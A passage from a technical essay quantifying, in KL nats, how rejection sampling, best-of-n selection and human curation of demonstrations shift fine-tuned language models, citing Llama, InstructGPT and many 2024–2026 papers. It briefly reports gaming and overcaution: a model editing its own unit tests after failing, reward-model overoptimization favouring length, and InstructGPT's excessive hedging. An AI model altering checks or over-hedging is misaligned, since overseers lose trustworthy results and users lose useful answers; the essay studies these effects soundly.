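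Fewer prompts drop out when the model gets more attempts at each one. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, the chance of getting no correct answer is 15% with 192 attempts and 92% with eight. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) drops a prompt after five attempts without a passing response. At that limit, a prompt with a 10% pass rate has a 41% chance of being kept.

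In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in DeepMath, a harder benchmark, and nearly always failed on about 18%. Losing all of that 18% would shift the prompt distribution by 0.20 nats. A correctness filter changes almost nothing on the 40%, so the shift in responses comes from the problems in between.

Filtering out hard prompts can make the model worse. For coding data, Llama 3's developers had earlier versions of the model judge each response for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks on both. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. The developers then revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. This restores the prompts, but a revised response is no longer a random sample from the model,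 so the acceptance rate can't be used to calculate how much optimization went into it.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* uses less compute by drawing extra samples only where they are needed. Each of two models first gives one greedy response per row, choosing the most probable next token at every step. If that response fails, the same model generates more samples for the row, 32 from the smaller model or eight from the larger. About 82% of the 6,938 final training examples are greedy responses. These are not random draws either, and their share cannot be converted directly into nats.

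Other developers select prompts deliberately. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a prompt only if the current SFT model gets at least two responses right and at least two wrong. With four responses per prompt, even a prompt that the model solves half the time passes only 37.5% of the time. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project on training data for reasoning, uses a language model to rate the difficulty of its coding questions and keeps the hardest. This shifts the mix toward harder prompts, whereas a correctness filter shifts it toward easier ones. Choosing prompts does not favour one answer over another, so it adds no response shift of its own.

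### What published recipes disclose

Lambert writes that the details of rejection sampling are poorly documented, including which prompts to use and how to choose the reward model. In *Llama 2* (2023), for example, Meta sampled K answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, but the paper does not give K. It plots rewards for up to 100 samples and discusses temperatures for 10 to 100 samples. For Llama 3, Meta used between 10 and 30 samples per prompt.

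More recent reports often check correctness automatically and give more numbers. In *LightReasoner* (2025), each model answers each of the 7,473 grade-school math training problems in GSM8K once, and between 4,000 and 7,000 answers remain after filtering, depending on the model. Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per GSM8K problem, about two-thirds of them correct, and trained one comparison model on only the correct ones. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes sampling four responses per query from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and keeping about a million examples.

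In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about weather data. Each model made eight attempts per question, and an attempt qualified only if it had a fully correct answer and a recorded call to the right tool. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 31.7% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter model 55.0%. The same filter therefore applied almost twice as many nats of optimization to the smaller model.

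| Recipe | Candidates per prompt | What stays in the data | Rounds | Nats from the sampled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | K, undisclosed | Highest reward-model score | Five model versions | Undisclosed; 1.40–3.62 per round if K was 10–100 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10–30 | Highest reward-model score, then a quality filter | 6 | 1.40–2.43 per round, plus at most 1.39 for the filter |
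| *LightReasoner* | 1 | Correct answers | 1 | 0.07–0.62 |
| Le Roux and colleagues, correct samples only | 16 | Correct answers | 1 | About 0.40 |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | 4 | Responses that pass three filters | 1 | Rate not given with the recipe |
| Chaudhry, mixed prompts | 192 | All distinct correct answers | 1 | 0.88 |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 | Correct answers with tool use, at most two per question | 1 | 1.15 (4B) and 0.60 (27B), before the limit of two |
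| *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* | 8 | First passing response | 1 | Rate not given with the recipe |

The table's figures for the correctness filters are pooled and include the shift in prompts. All the figures apply only to the selected part of the training data. In Llama 3's multilingual SFT data, for example, 18.8% of the examples came from rejection sampling. The developers skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no gains there.

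The number of rounds matters more for best-of-n than for a pass-or-fail test. Suppose each round's model imitates its selected data perfectly. With a correctness test, every response passes after one round, so further rounds with the same test don't change the model. With best-of-n, each round still shifts the model toward higher-scoring responses. Two rounds of best-of-10 with the same reward model amount to best-of-100, and six rounds amount to best-of-1,000,000, which has a KL divergence of 12.8 nats from the original model. In practice, no model imitates its data perfectly, and Llama 3's developers collected new preference data in every round, so their selection did not follow one fixed score.

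Chaudhry also ran three rounds on the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved in some but not all of its eight grading attempts. In a single round, 6,653 of 14,016 samples passed (47%), compared with 7,828 when the same number of samples was spread over three rounds. If the first of the three rounds passed at the single-round rate, the next two averaged about 60%, so the optimization from filtering fell from 0.75 nats per round to about 0.51.

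### Correctness checks and learned scores

A checker that accepts exactly the correct responses makes each of them more likely by the same factor, so all of its nats go towards correctness. Only the checker's errors can direct nats towards a wrong target, because an incorrect response that passes gains the same factor as a correct one, 1/a, where a is the acceptance rate. Suppose 10% of responses are correct and the checker also passes 1% of the incorrect ones. The acceptance rate is then 10.9%, and about 8% of the training data is wrong. Drawing more samples does not raise that share, whereas best-of-n has more chances to select an incorrect response with a high score as n grows.

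Real checkers make errors. Chaudhry's first rule for reading answers required an exact format, and in a run of 49,600 completions it marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong. Training on the completions that passed would have taught the model a format as well as arithmetic, but Chaudhry replaced the rule before any training. The final version still counts a completion as wrong if it reaches the limit of 4,352 tokens, which favours shorter reasoning. For some of Llama 3's synthetic coding data, the model wrote its own unit tests, and after a failure it could change either the code or the tests. Checking only the final answer also lets through flawed reasoning that reaches the right number, and Llama 3's developers trained reward models to catch this.

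A preference can also enter after the correctness check. When more than two attempts qualify, Yu and colleagues prefer those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. On a question where all eight attempts qualify, this ranking applies the 0.83 nats of optimization calculated above for the top two of eight, none of which selects for correctness.

With a learned score, selection depends on how well the score tracks quality. If the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, keeping the top quarter by score takes 1.39 nats of optimization and raises average quality by 0.64 standard deviations. It also raises the part of the score unrelated to quality, such as a bias toward length, by 1.10 standard deviations. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one way to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n, which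 is to give less weight to candidates with uncertain scores.

Some learned scores rely on a known answer. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses a teacher model to write several chains of reasoning for each example. A second model measures how much each chain raises the probability of the correct recommendation. The highest-scoring chain enters the data only if it raises that probability. The correct recommendation is fixed in advance, so the second model's errors affect only which reasoning the data contains.

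Errors in the reward models could affect Llama 2's later versions at two stages. The developers first fine-tuned on the highest-reward responses, then continued from that checkpoint with PPO, which again optimized a reward-model score.

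## Demonstrations chosen by human raters

People who build fine-tuning data can shape the writing itself by choosing the writers and telling them what a good answer looks like, whereas a checking program can only accept or reject existing responses. The strength of some of this selection can be measured in nats, but for human-written text the measurement needs a baseline other than the pretrained model.

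### Where people select

Selection for InstructGPT began with hiring, when Ouyang and colleagues tested how closely candidates' judgements matched the researchers' own in flagging sensitive text and ranking model outputs. Candidates also answered some delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and an average score of 6. The people who passed wrote the demonstrations, ranked outputs for the reward model and carried out the main evaluations.

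The pass rate of a screening test limits how much selection it can apply. If one candidate in ten passes, and all the candidates would have written equal amounts, the text from those who pass is at most 2.30 nats from what the whole group would have written. The true figure is probably much lower, because someone who failed could also have written a typical good answer.

Written guidelines are the next source of optimization. The InstructGPT researchers wrote instructions for both writing demonstrations and ranking outputs, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, also mentions direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. Guidelines have no acceptance rate because applying them doesn't involve discarding demonstrations. To measure their effect, a developer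 would need the same people to answer the same prompts without the guidelines.

Reviewers can then score the finished demonstrations and drop the weak ones, or send them back. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web-research tasks, paid 30 annotators $50 for each demonstration. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Two independent teams of two reviewers then examined every demonstration, and the original annotator revised it in response to both. The teams shared a $20 bonus per review, with 80% going to the team that gave the more useful feedback. These demonstrations were for a benchmark, but a developer could collect SFT data in the same way. The process probably improves the demonstrations a great deal, yet the acceptance rate could be 100%, in which case the rule for filters would give zero nats.

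In some recent SFT datasets, models rather than people write the demonstrations. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025), a report on a small reasoning model, describes millions of instruction–response pairs annotated by open-source models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed similarly as annotators in small-scale tests. Human selection still influences such data indirectly, through whatever feedback was used to train the annotator models.

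### Counting from the human pool

The best-of-n formula assumes that all n candidates are independent draws from the model whose movement it measures, but human demonstrations are not samples from the pretrained model π0. π0 might produce a contractor's answer once in 10^30 attempts, and fine-tuning can raise that answer's probability by more than the factor of n that limits best-of-n sampling. The formula also gives zero movement for n = 1, although training on a single unselected demonstration per prompt can move a model a long way.

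Selection among demonstrations can still be counted against the unfiltered pool, meaning everything the writers produced before anyone removed the weaker answers. Let h be the distribution of the unfiltered pool and s the distribution of what remains. Then

KL(s‖π0) = KL(s‖h) + Σ s(y) · ln[h(y)/π0(y)].

The first term measures the selection and equals −ln a, as for any other filter, if reviewers keep a share a of the demonstrations for each prompt by a consistent standard. The second term measures the difference between human writing and the pretrained model's output, averaged over the demonstrations that remain.

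If the pretrained model π0 writes the fuller of the two gymnastics summaries 10% of the time and human writers do so half the time, the unfiltered pool is 0.51 nats from π0. An editor who keeps only the fuller summaries applies 0.69 nats of selection, as does one who keeps only the less detailed ones. However, the first editor leaves the data 2.30 nats from π0, while the second leaves it 0.11 nats away, closer than before selection.

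### Choosing among a model's own outputs

People can also select from text that a model wrote, and the earlier formulas come closer to applying in this case. OpenAI did this with the early instruction-following models it sold through its API. It said in its 2022 announcement that the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the InstructGPT paper but a "slightly different training method". *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by Scale AI, which supplies human labelers, describes the method behind one of these models, davinci-002, as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples. According to OpenAI's index of its models, those samples had to score 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI trained davinci-002's successor, davinci-003, using PPO against a reward model.

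Keeping only top-rated samples is a filter, but noise in human ratings weakens it. Suppose 5% of samples earn the top mark. With a perfectly consistent rater, the filter applies 3.00 nats of optimization. If instead half the samples are decent, each decent one has a 10% chance of the top mark, and the others have none, the acceptance rate is still 5%, but the filter only doubles the probability of each decent sample, which is 0.69 nats. Both figures are measured relative to the model that wrote the samples, so they exclude any selection from earlier feedback that shaped that model.

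*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people pick one output from several. Its motivating case is Midjourney, which generates four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. The analysis applies equally to text.

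In their model, a person sees K independent outputs and picks output k with probability

exp(r_k) / [exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)],

where r is the underlying reward, a number for how much people like an output. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model that developers commonly use to train reward models. An output with a one-point advantage wins 73% of the time.

The density ratio follows from two steps. A response y can appear in any of the K positions, which contributes a factor of K, and it then has to win against the K − 1 others. Averaging over those others gives

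H(y) = E[K · exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y_1)) + … + exp(r(y_(K−1))))].

The fraction without the K is a probability, so H always lies between 0 and K. As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches K times the average of exp(r), and H approaches exp(r(y)) divided by that average. This is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1. If a new model learns the selected data exactly and people choose from its outputs in the same way, the next round multiplies by exp(r) again. After t rounds the total factor is exp(t·r), up to normalization, which matches KL-regularized optimization with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, even without a trained reward model or an explicit KL penalty.

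This equivalence holds only in the limit of large K, and people rarely compare more than a few outputs. If the fuller summary starts at 10% and has a one-point advantage, one round gives the following results.

| Choice rule | Share of fuller summaries | KL from the sampled model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice, K = 2 | 14.2% | 0.01 |
| Noisy choice, K = 4 | 17.7% | 0.03 |
| Noisy choice, K → ∞ | 23.2% | 0.07 |
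| Error-free choice, K = 4 | 34.4% | 0.22 |

The best-of-n formula remains an upper bound on the KL when choices are noisy. Picking with these probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each reward and taking the highest total. A human choice among K outputs is therefore best-of-K on a noisy score, and the noise can only lower the KL.

Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of the reduction. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they share one underlying reward that is normally distributed across responses, and each independently follows the noisy choice model, a choice between two responses applies about 0.12 nats of optimization, compared with 0.19 for an error-free choice.

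The calculation changes when the outputs come from several models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 150,000 prompts for which people ranked three candidate outputs. Many of the prompts came with two candidates, and the developers generated the third with a randomly chosen model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, but someone could also fine-tune on the winners. The density ratio, measured against the average of the three sources, still could not exceed three, but the KL could exceed the best-of-3 figure of 0.43 nats. If one source always won and its outputs never overlapped with the others', the KL would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

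### Repeated selection

Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated choices push a model towards the highest reward it can reach. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

[(K−1)/K] · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the starting model can produce. Progress continues for as long as the outputs differ in reward, so in the limit the variation disappears. The proof assumes bounded rewards and models that reproduce their training data exactly.

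The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, and an image classifier simulated the human choices. In each round, the current model generated 50,000 images, the simulated choices kept 2,500, and the next model trained on those. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed towards airplanes over ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. Human raters who reward confident-sounding answers could similarly skew a model towards topics where it is easy to sound confident, although no people took part in this experiment.

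Mixing in real images, at a ratio of two real to one selected, kept the classes roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit for mixtures of this kind. If each round uses λ selected samples for every sample from a fixed reference distribution, and the process starts at that distribution, the KL from it never exceeds

−ln[1 − λ(K−1)],

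provided λ is below 1/(K−1). With choices among four outputs and one selected sample for every five reference samples, the limit is 0.92 nats, however many rounds follow. An SFT set that combines human demonstrations with top-rated model outputs has the same structure, so a large share of demonstrations can keep repeated selection from running away.

That protection concerns distance and does not ensure that people choose well. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a fraction φ of malicious choosers who follow a different reward, r′. For large K, each round multiplies a response's probability by

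(1−φ) · exp(r)/E[exp(r)] + φ · exp(r′)/E[exp(r′)].

If exp(r) and exp(r′) have a positive covariance under the current model, the average of exp(r) still cannot fall. If the covariance is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, and adding real data is not enough to restore it. Wei and Zhang have in mind saboteurs paid by a commercial rival, but the formula applies equally well to a group of honest raters who like something that users don't.

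Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that people's preferences drift towards the average features of what the model shows them, rather than staying fixed. When all the training data comes from people's selections, an output with a large enough early lead can displace all others, because the model produces more of it and people come to prefer it. When reference data makes up a large enough share of the training data, the process has a single stable outcome regardless of the starting point. Experiments on CIFAR-10 images and on news text from GPT-2 supported the theory. This drift is probably minor for an ordinary SFT set, which is assembled in one or two passes. It matters more when a team of raters works with successive versions of one model for months, or when users select the data across many deployments.

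### When the same people write and judge

Selection by people becomes a problem for the KL budget if their mistakes resemble those of the later reward model. Suppose reviewers keep the top quarter of demonstrations by a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. As calculated for learned scores, this raises quality by 0.64 standard deviations and the reviewers' errors by 1.10. If the reward model makes exactly the same errors, and the fine-tuned model copies the selected data, the reference model's responses already carry 1.10 standard deviations of unearned reward. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 0.33. With unrelated errors it is zero, and the only lasting effect on the reward is the gain in quality. (All this assumes normal distributions.)

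When the same team writes demonstrations and ranks outputs, its errors in the two jobs are likely to be related. InstructGPT's contractors were hired partly because they ranked outputs as the researchers did. Their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. A contractor who believes that a good answer sounds confident can write confident demonstrations and also rate confident outputs too highly.

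The same guidelines can shape both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when different people work on each stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that for each principle its developers explicitly trained for in reinforcement learning, they included a small amount of targeted SFT data "to seed the desired behavior". This sensibly gives reinforcement learning something to reinforce, but if the developers have misjudged a principle, the model already leans towards the mistake before any KL penalty applies.

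There is much less evidence that this has caused harm. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and went on to discuss the cannonball's size and density. The researchers suspected that their instructions to reward "epistemic humility" had led labelers to prefer hedged outputs, and that the reward model had learned this preference. The same instructions could have affected the demonstrations, but the paper does not attribute the hedging to them.

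This SFT data probably contributed little to any tendency of the reward model to score long, careful answers highly, because the demonstrations were short. Their median length was 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts, which leaves little room for hedging. On one toxicity test, the SFT baseline produced the least toxic output of all the models, but also the least popular, possibly because its answers were very short or degenerate.

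InstructGPT's policies started from a model trained for two passes through the demonstrations, mixed with 10% pretraining text, and the KL penalty used the same model as its reference. Ouyang and colleagues chose that model's learning rate for low loss on held-out data. They used reward-model score to pick a separate SFT model, trained for 16 passes, as a baseline for comparison. The earlier description of the reward model selecting InstructGPT's reference model was therefore wrong.

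The same paper reports two tests of whether the raters' preferences were particular to them. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the training groups' preferences 72.4% of the time and the excluded group's 69.6% of the time. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the whole team, and the final policy did not appeal only to the people who had trained it. However, if people broadly share a bias toward confident prose, using separate teams to write and judge will not remove it.

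In a fairly simple direct test, two separate teams would write demonstrations for the same prompts, and a developer would train one SFT model on each team's demonstrations and one reward model on each team's comparisons. If shared raters matter, each reward model should overrate its own team's SFT model relative to independent experts' ratings.

### Demonstrations as a trusted sample

There is a strong case for not treating demonstrations as proxy optimization. A developer who wants a model to write good summaries may have no better standard than summaries written by skilled people. *RLHF Deciphered* describes SFT as a "behaviorist" approach, which copies behaviour that people find desirable without stating what makes it desirable. Without an explicit score, the model has nothing to exploit. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning* accordingly refers to human-generated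 "ground truth" responses.

On this view, the nats between the pretrained model and the human pool represent information about the task, and penalizing them would hold the model back from the behaviour its developers want. Human writers also do not search through thousands of variants for the one that a flawed judge rates highest, and their mistakes are ordinary human ones. Even fairly strict selection from a pool of their work can only return text that a person wrote, and the pool is unlikely to contain the strange high-scoring text that reinforcement learning can find.

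The InstructGPT results fit this view. Labelers preferred the model trained only on demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. Those labelers belonged to the team that wrote the demonstrations, so their judgments are not independent, but held-out labelers ranked the models similarly.

The argument is convincing for the second term of the decomposition above, the difference between human writing and the pretrained model. It is weaker for the first term, the selection within the pool, because a score decides which demonstrations stay. How much weaker depends on who gives the score. An expert who checks proofs and a contractor who marks essays for overall impression could each apply 1.39 nats of selection by keeping one demonstration in four, but the expert's errors probably have little in common with those of a reward model trained on contractors' preferences.

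The argument also does not extend to top-rated model outputs, even when the same skilled people rate them. The raters may recognize a good answer, but the model generated the candidates, and some may look better than they are. An SFT set like davinci-002's, which includes both demonstrations and highly rated samples, therefore mixes text that can reasonably be trusted with text selected for its rating.

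## What a model learns from selected samples

Filters and best-of-n sampling change a data set, but the reference model changes only when a developer fine-tunes it on that data. The SFT loss is the average of −ln π(y) over the example responses, so training raises the probability of whatever the data set contains. The loss contains no reward, but if someone selected the examples by a score, imitating them tends to raise that score too, which makes SFT on selected samples a form of reward optimization.

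### A lower bound on the reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this kind of SFT maximizes a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out the derivation. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, so a policy's expected reward is its pass rate. The samples come from a model μ that passes a share a of the time. Reweighting those samples gives the pass rate of any other policy π:

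pass rate of π = E[R(y) · π(y)/μ(y)],

where R is the reward and the average runs over samples from μ. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting π(y)/μ(y) in place of u gives

pass rate of π ≥ a · (1 + E₊[ln π(y) − ln μ(y)]),

where E₊ averages over the accepted samples only. The term ln π(y) is the only part that depends on the policy being trained, and its average over accepted samples is what SFT maximizes. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the pass rate.

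The guarantee is exact before training, when π and μ are the same, and gets looser as π moves away from μ. If μ passes 10% of the time, a student that imitates the accepted samples perfectly always passes, but the bound guarantees only a 33% pass rate. No training method can produce a policy that always passes with a smaller KL divergence from μ than this student's 2.30 nats.

Qin and Springenberg also propose a tighter bound, which gives more weight to examples that the student has become more likely to produce. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this variant with the weights clipped between 0.2 and 1.8.

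*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradients of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful samples and REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. These gradients determine how each method changes the model's parameters. REINFORCE raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing and all successes count equally, so the REINFORCE gradient is the SFT gradient on the successes multiplied by the share of samples that succeeded. The two methods therefore push the model in the same direction, but at a 10% success rate and the same learning rate, the REINFORCE step is a tenth the size of the SFT step.

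This equality requires samples from the current model. After the first update, the stored samples are slightly out of date, and a developer who makes several passes through them is training toward a fixed target. Corrêa and colleagues cover older samples with a second result, which multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance weight, a ratio that corrects for the sample having come from a different model.

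*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites SFT on a demonstration as reinforcement learning with a reward for reproducing it exactly, divided by the probability the model currently gives it. This correction can be very large for text from another source, because the model may give that text a tiny probability. Reinforcement learning practically never samples an answer with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so it cannot reinforce that answer. SFT can train on it directly, so a model can learn behaviour it would never have produced itself.

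### What the filter leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the samples that pass a filter is equivalent to reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that SFT on weighted samples fits the sampler's distribution multiplied by the weights. To reach the optimum of KL-penalized training, a sample from the reference model needs a weight proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A pass-or-fail filter gives weight only to successes, which is the limit of this weighting as β goes to zero.

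In the earlier example, the reference model writes the fuller summary 10% of the time, the reward model scores it one point higher, and β is 0.455. The correct weights are then 9 for each fuller summary and 1 for each barer one. SFT on the weighted data produces the 50% policy, which is 0.51 nats from the reference model. Discarding the barer summaries instead produces a policy that always writes the fuller one, at 2.30 nats. If each fuller summary earns one point and the KL penalty is subtracted, the 50% policy averages 0.27, the reference model 0.10, and the filtered policy −0.05. By the standard of KL-penalized training, imitating the filtered data perfectly would therefore be worse than leaving the reference model unchanged.

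Developers limit the divergence mainly by stopping training early. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training autonomous agents, notes that filtered fine-tuning penalizes divergence only implicitly, by limiting the number of training rounds. The model's shift therefore depends on training settings as well as the filter.

### Five generations of planning models

Corrêa and colleagues tested repeated imitation on three kinds of planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a model rearranges stacks of blocks into a target configuration. In Rovers, it directs robots that analyse soil and take pictures on Mars. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid without trapping them in corners. Each domain had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty. Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, attempted all of them, and a program checked its plans. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the valid plans, had the new model try the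 same tasks, and repeated the cycle, training a separate model for each domain.

The training set contained successful attempts from all earlier generations, with at most one per task. When a task had several valid attempts, the researchers kept the one with the shortest plan and broke ties by the number of reasoning tokens. This selects for brevity as well as correctness.

Five generations of training, without a hand-written reward function or a reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the number of solved tasks by 196% in Blocksworld (from 52 to 154), 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. The Blocksworld model also found longer plans, many of up to 35 steps, while the original model's plans mostly stopped at 20.

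The models were trained and tested on the same set of tasks, so memorized solutions could account for part of the gain, but not all of it. The first new Blocksworld generation trained on solutions to about 52 tasks and then solved about 110, so more than half of its successes were on tasks it had not trained on. The original model might have solved some of these on another attempt.

A control run separates selection from the other effects of training. When Corrêa and colleagues kept every attempt, valid or not, the number of solved Blocksworld tasks still rose from 52 to 79. They attribute this to better command of the planning language's syntax and more reliable instruction-following. The unselected data contained zero selection nats, yet the model solved about 50% more tasks. Selection accounts for most of the remaining gain, and training with it needed far less data, with 356 examples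 for the fifth generation against 4,017 in the control.

Corrêa and colleagues are mainly concerned with unintended selection, in which users share the outputs they like and developers scrape the web to train the next model. They point out that GPT-3.5's training data included web text from after GPT-3's release, some of it written with GPT-3. A recent pretrained model π0 may therefore already reflect some selection by users, under a reward that nobody specified.

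### Three ways to distil best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute because every answer requires n attempts. Several groups have tried to distil it by training a student model to give in one attempt what best-of-n gives in n. Their results show how much the student's distance from its starting model depends on the training method.

The obvious method is plain SFT on the winners. This minimizes

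KL(best-of-n‖student),

the forward KL, which averages over the winners. The loss is high if the student gives a winner almost no probability, but it barely rises if the student occasionally produces something that is not in the data at all.

Suppose a student imitates best-of-4 perfectly in 99% of its responses, and the other 1% are one particular garbled text to which the sampled model gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The SFT loss is only 0.01 nats above its minimum. The student's KL from the sampled model, however, is about 1.26 nats, twice the 0.64 nats of best-of-4 itself. The backward KL,

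KL(student‖best-of-n),

averages over the student's own responses, and the same fault adds at least 0.62 nats to it.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimize the backward KL. The student samples responses, and PPO rewards it according to the probability that best-of-n would have produced them. A simpler version of their objective is

(n−1) · E[ln F(y)] − KL(student‖πref),

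where F(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score below y. This has the same form as ordinary KL-penalized training, with n setting the strength of the penalty. To estimate F, the researchers score a batch of reference responses to each prompt in advance. A batch of 250 gave results that a statistical test could not distinguish from a batch of 600 on any of 5,000 prompts.

Their first test used a small GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, with a classifier rewarding positive ones. They trained about 30 versions with each method and measured each version's reward and its KL from the reference model. Of the versions that no other fine-tuned model beat on both measures, half came from variational best-of-n, 33% from PPO with an ordinary KL penalty, and the rest from two methods that learn from pairs of responses. Plain SFT on winners, with n between 10 and 600, diverged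 too far from the reference model to offer a good trade-off. Actual best-of-n sampling did better than any fine-tuned model.

A second test, on summaries of Reddit posts with n = 100, produced a similar ranking. For one post, a reward model not used in training scored the SFT model's summary 3.1, PPO's 4.6, variational best-of-n's 6.8 and actual best-of-n's 9.2. On average, too, variational best-of-n came closer to actual best-of-n than the other fine-tuned models did.

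*BOND* trains on a weighted average of the forward and backward KL, called the Jeffreys divergence. The forward part is SFT on winners, and the backward part is a reinforcement learning step that rewards the log-quantile of the student's own responses. In a summarization test with n = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences, while training on the forward KL alone produced responses at lower reward quantiles.

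The method also uses a moving anchor to avoid drawing large numbers of samples. The student learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from the anchor, a frozen copy of itself. The anchor is then updated to match the student, and the process repeats. If the student matched each target perfectly, ten repetitions would amount to best-of-1,024 sampling. The result would be 5.93 nats from the original model, although each target is at most 0.19 nats from the current anchor.

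The practical version draws one response from the student and two from the anchor, which is a running average of the student's parameters. The student's response receives a penalty of ln 16 only if it scores below both of the anchor's. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is ln 2, equal in size to the log of its quantile. On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the running average reached the same reward as an anchor updated only every 50 steps, with considerably less KL from the reference model. Reward and KL both rose steadily during training, and the trade-off between them was better than REINFORCE achieved at any of four KL penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1.

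| Method | What it minimizes | Whose responses it learns from | Reward and KL reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT on winners | Forward KL | The sampled model's | Diverged too far for its reward in the film-review test by Amini and colleagues |
| Variational best-of-n | Backward KL | The student's | Half of the best trade-offs among fine-tuned models in the same test |
| *BOND* | A mix of both | Both | More reward for the same KL than REINFORCE on Gemma 7B |

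The SFT data recipes described earlier mostly use plain SFT, the method that gives the least control over how far the student ends up from its starting point.

### Why the student misses its target

A small data set can leave the student either short of its target or far beyond it. For best-of-4, the KL of the whole distribution of winners from the sampled model is 0.64 nats, but a data set typically contains one or a few winners per prompt. A student that always repeated a single winner would have a KL of −ln p, where p is the sampled model's probability of that response. For the 200-token response considered earlier, with an average probability of 90% per token, that is 21 nats.

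Missing data can also prevent learning. Shu and colleagues calculate the cost to a policy that can produce only the stored responses. Compared with the best KL-penalized policy, its objective falls short by at least

β · ln(1/c),

where c is the probability that the best policy gives to the stored responses. Further passes through the data cannot reduce this cost. For long text, c is so small that a policy confined to the stored responses would do very badly, so a successful student must generalize from them to similar responses. The result is more informative about kinds of answer. If a correct approach turns up once in 1,000 samples, a developer needs on the order of 1,000 samples before the data is likely to contain it.

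The student may not fully fit its training data. The fifth Blocksworld generation had trained on valid solutions to 356 tasks but solved only 154 of the 1,000, so it solved at most 43% of those 356. In the two-summary example, a student trained only on the fuller summary that learned to write it half the time would have moved 0.51 nats rather than 2.30.

Selection nats also describe only the prompts in the data set. On other prompts, the student applies whatever regularities it has learned, which may not be the ones selection favoured. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on reference answers to medical exam questions and tested them on three medical benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model, but fell from 72.9% to 33.8% for a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. On new questions from the benchmark that supplied the training data, the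 larger model's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 38.9%.

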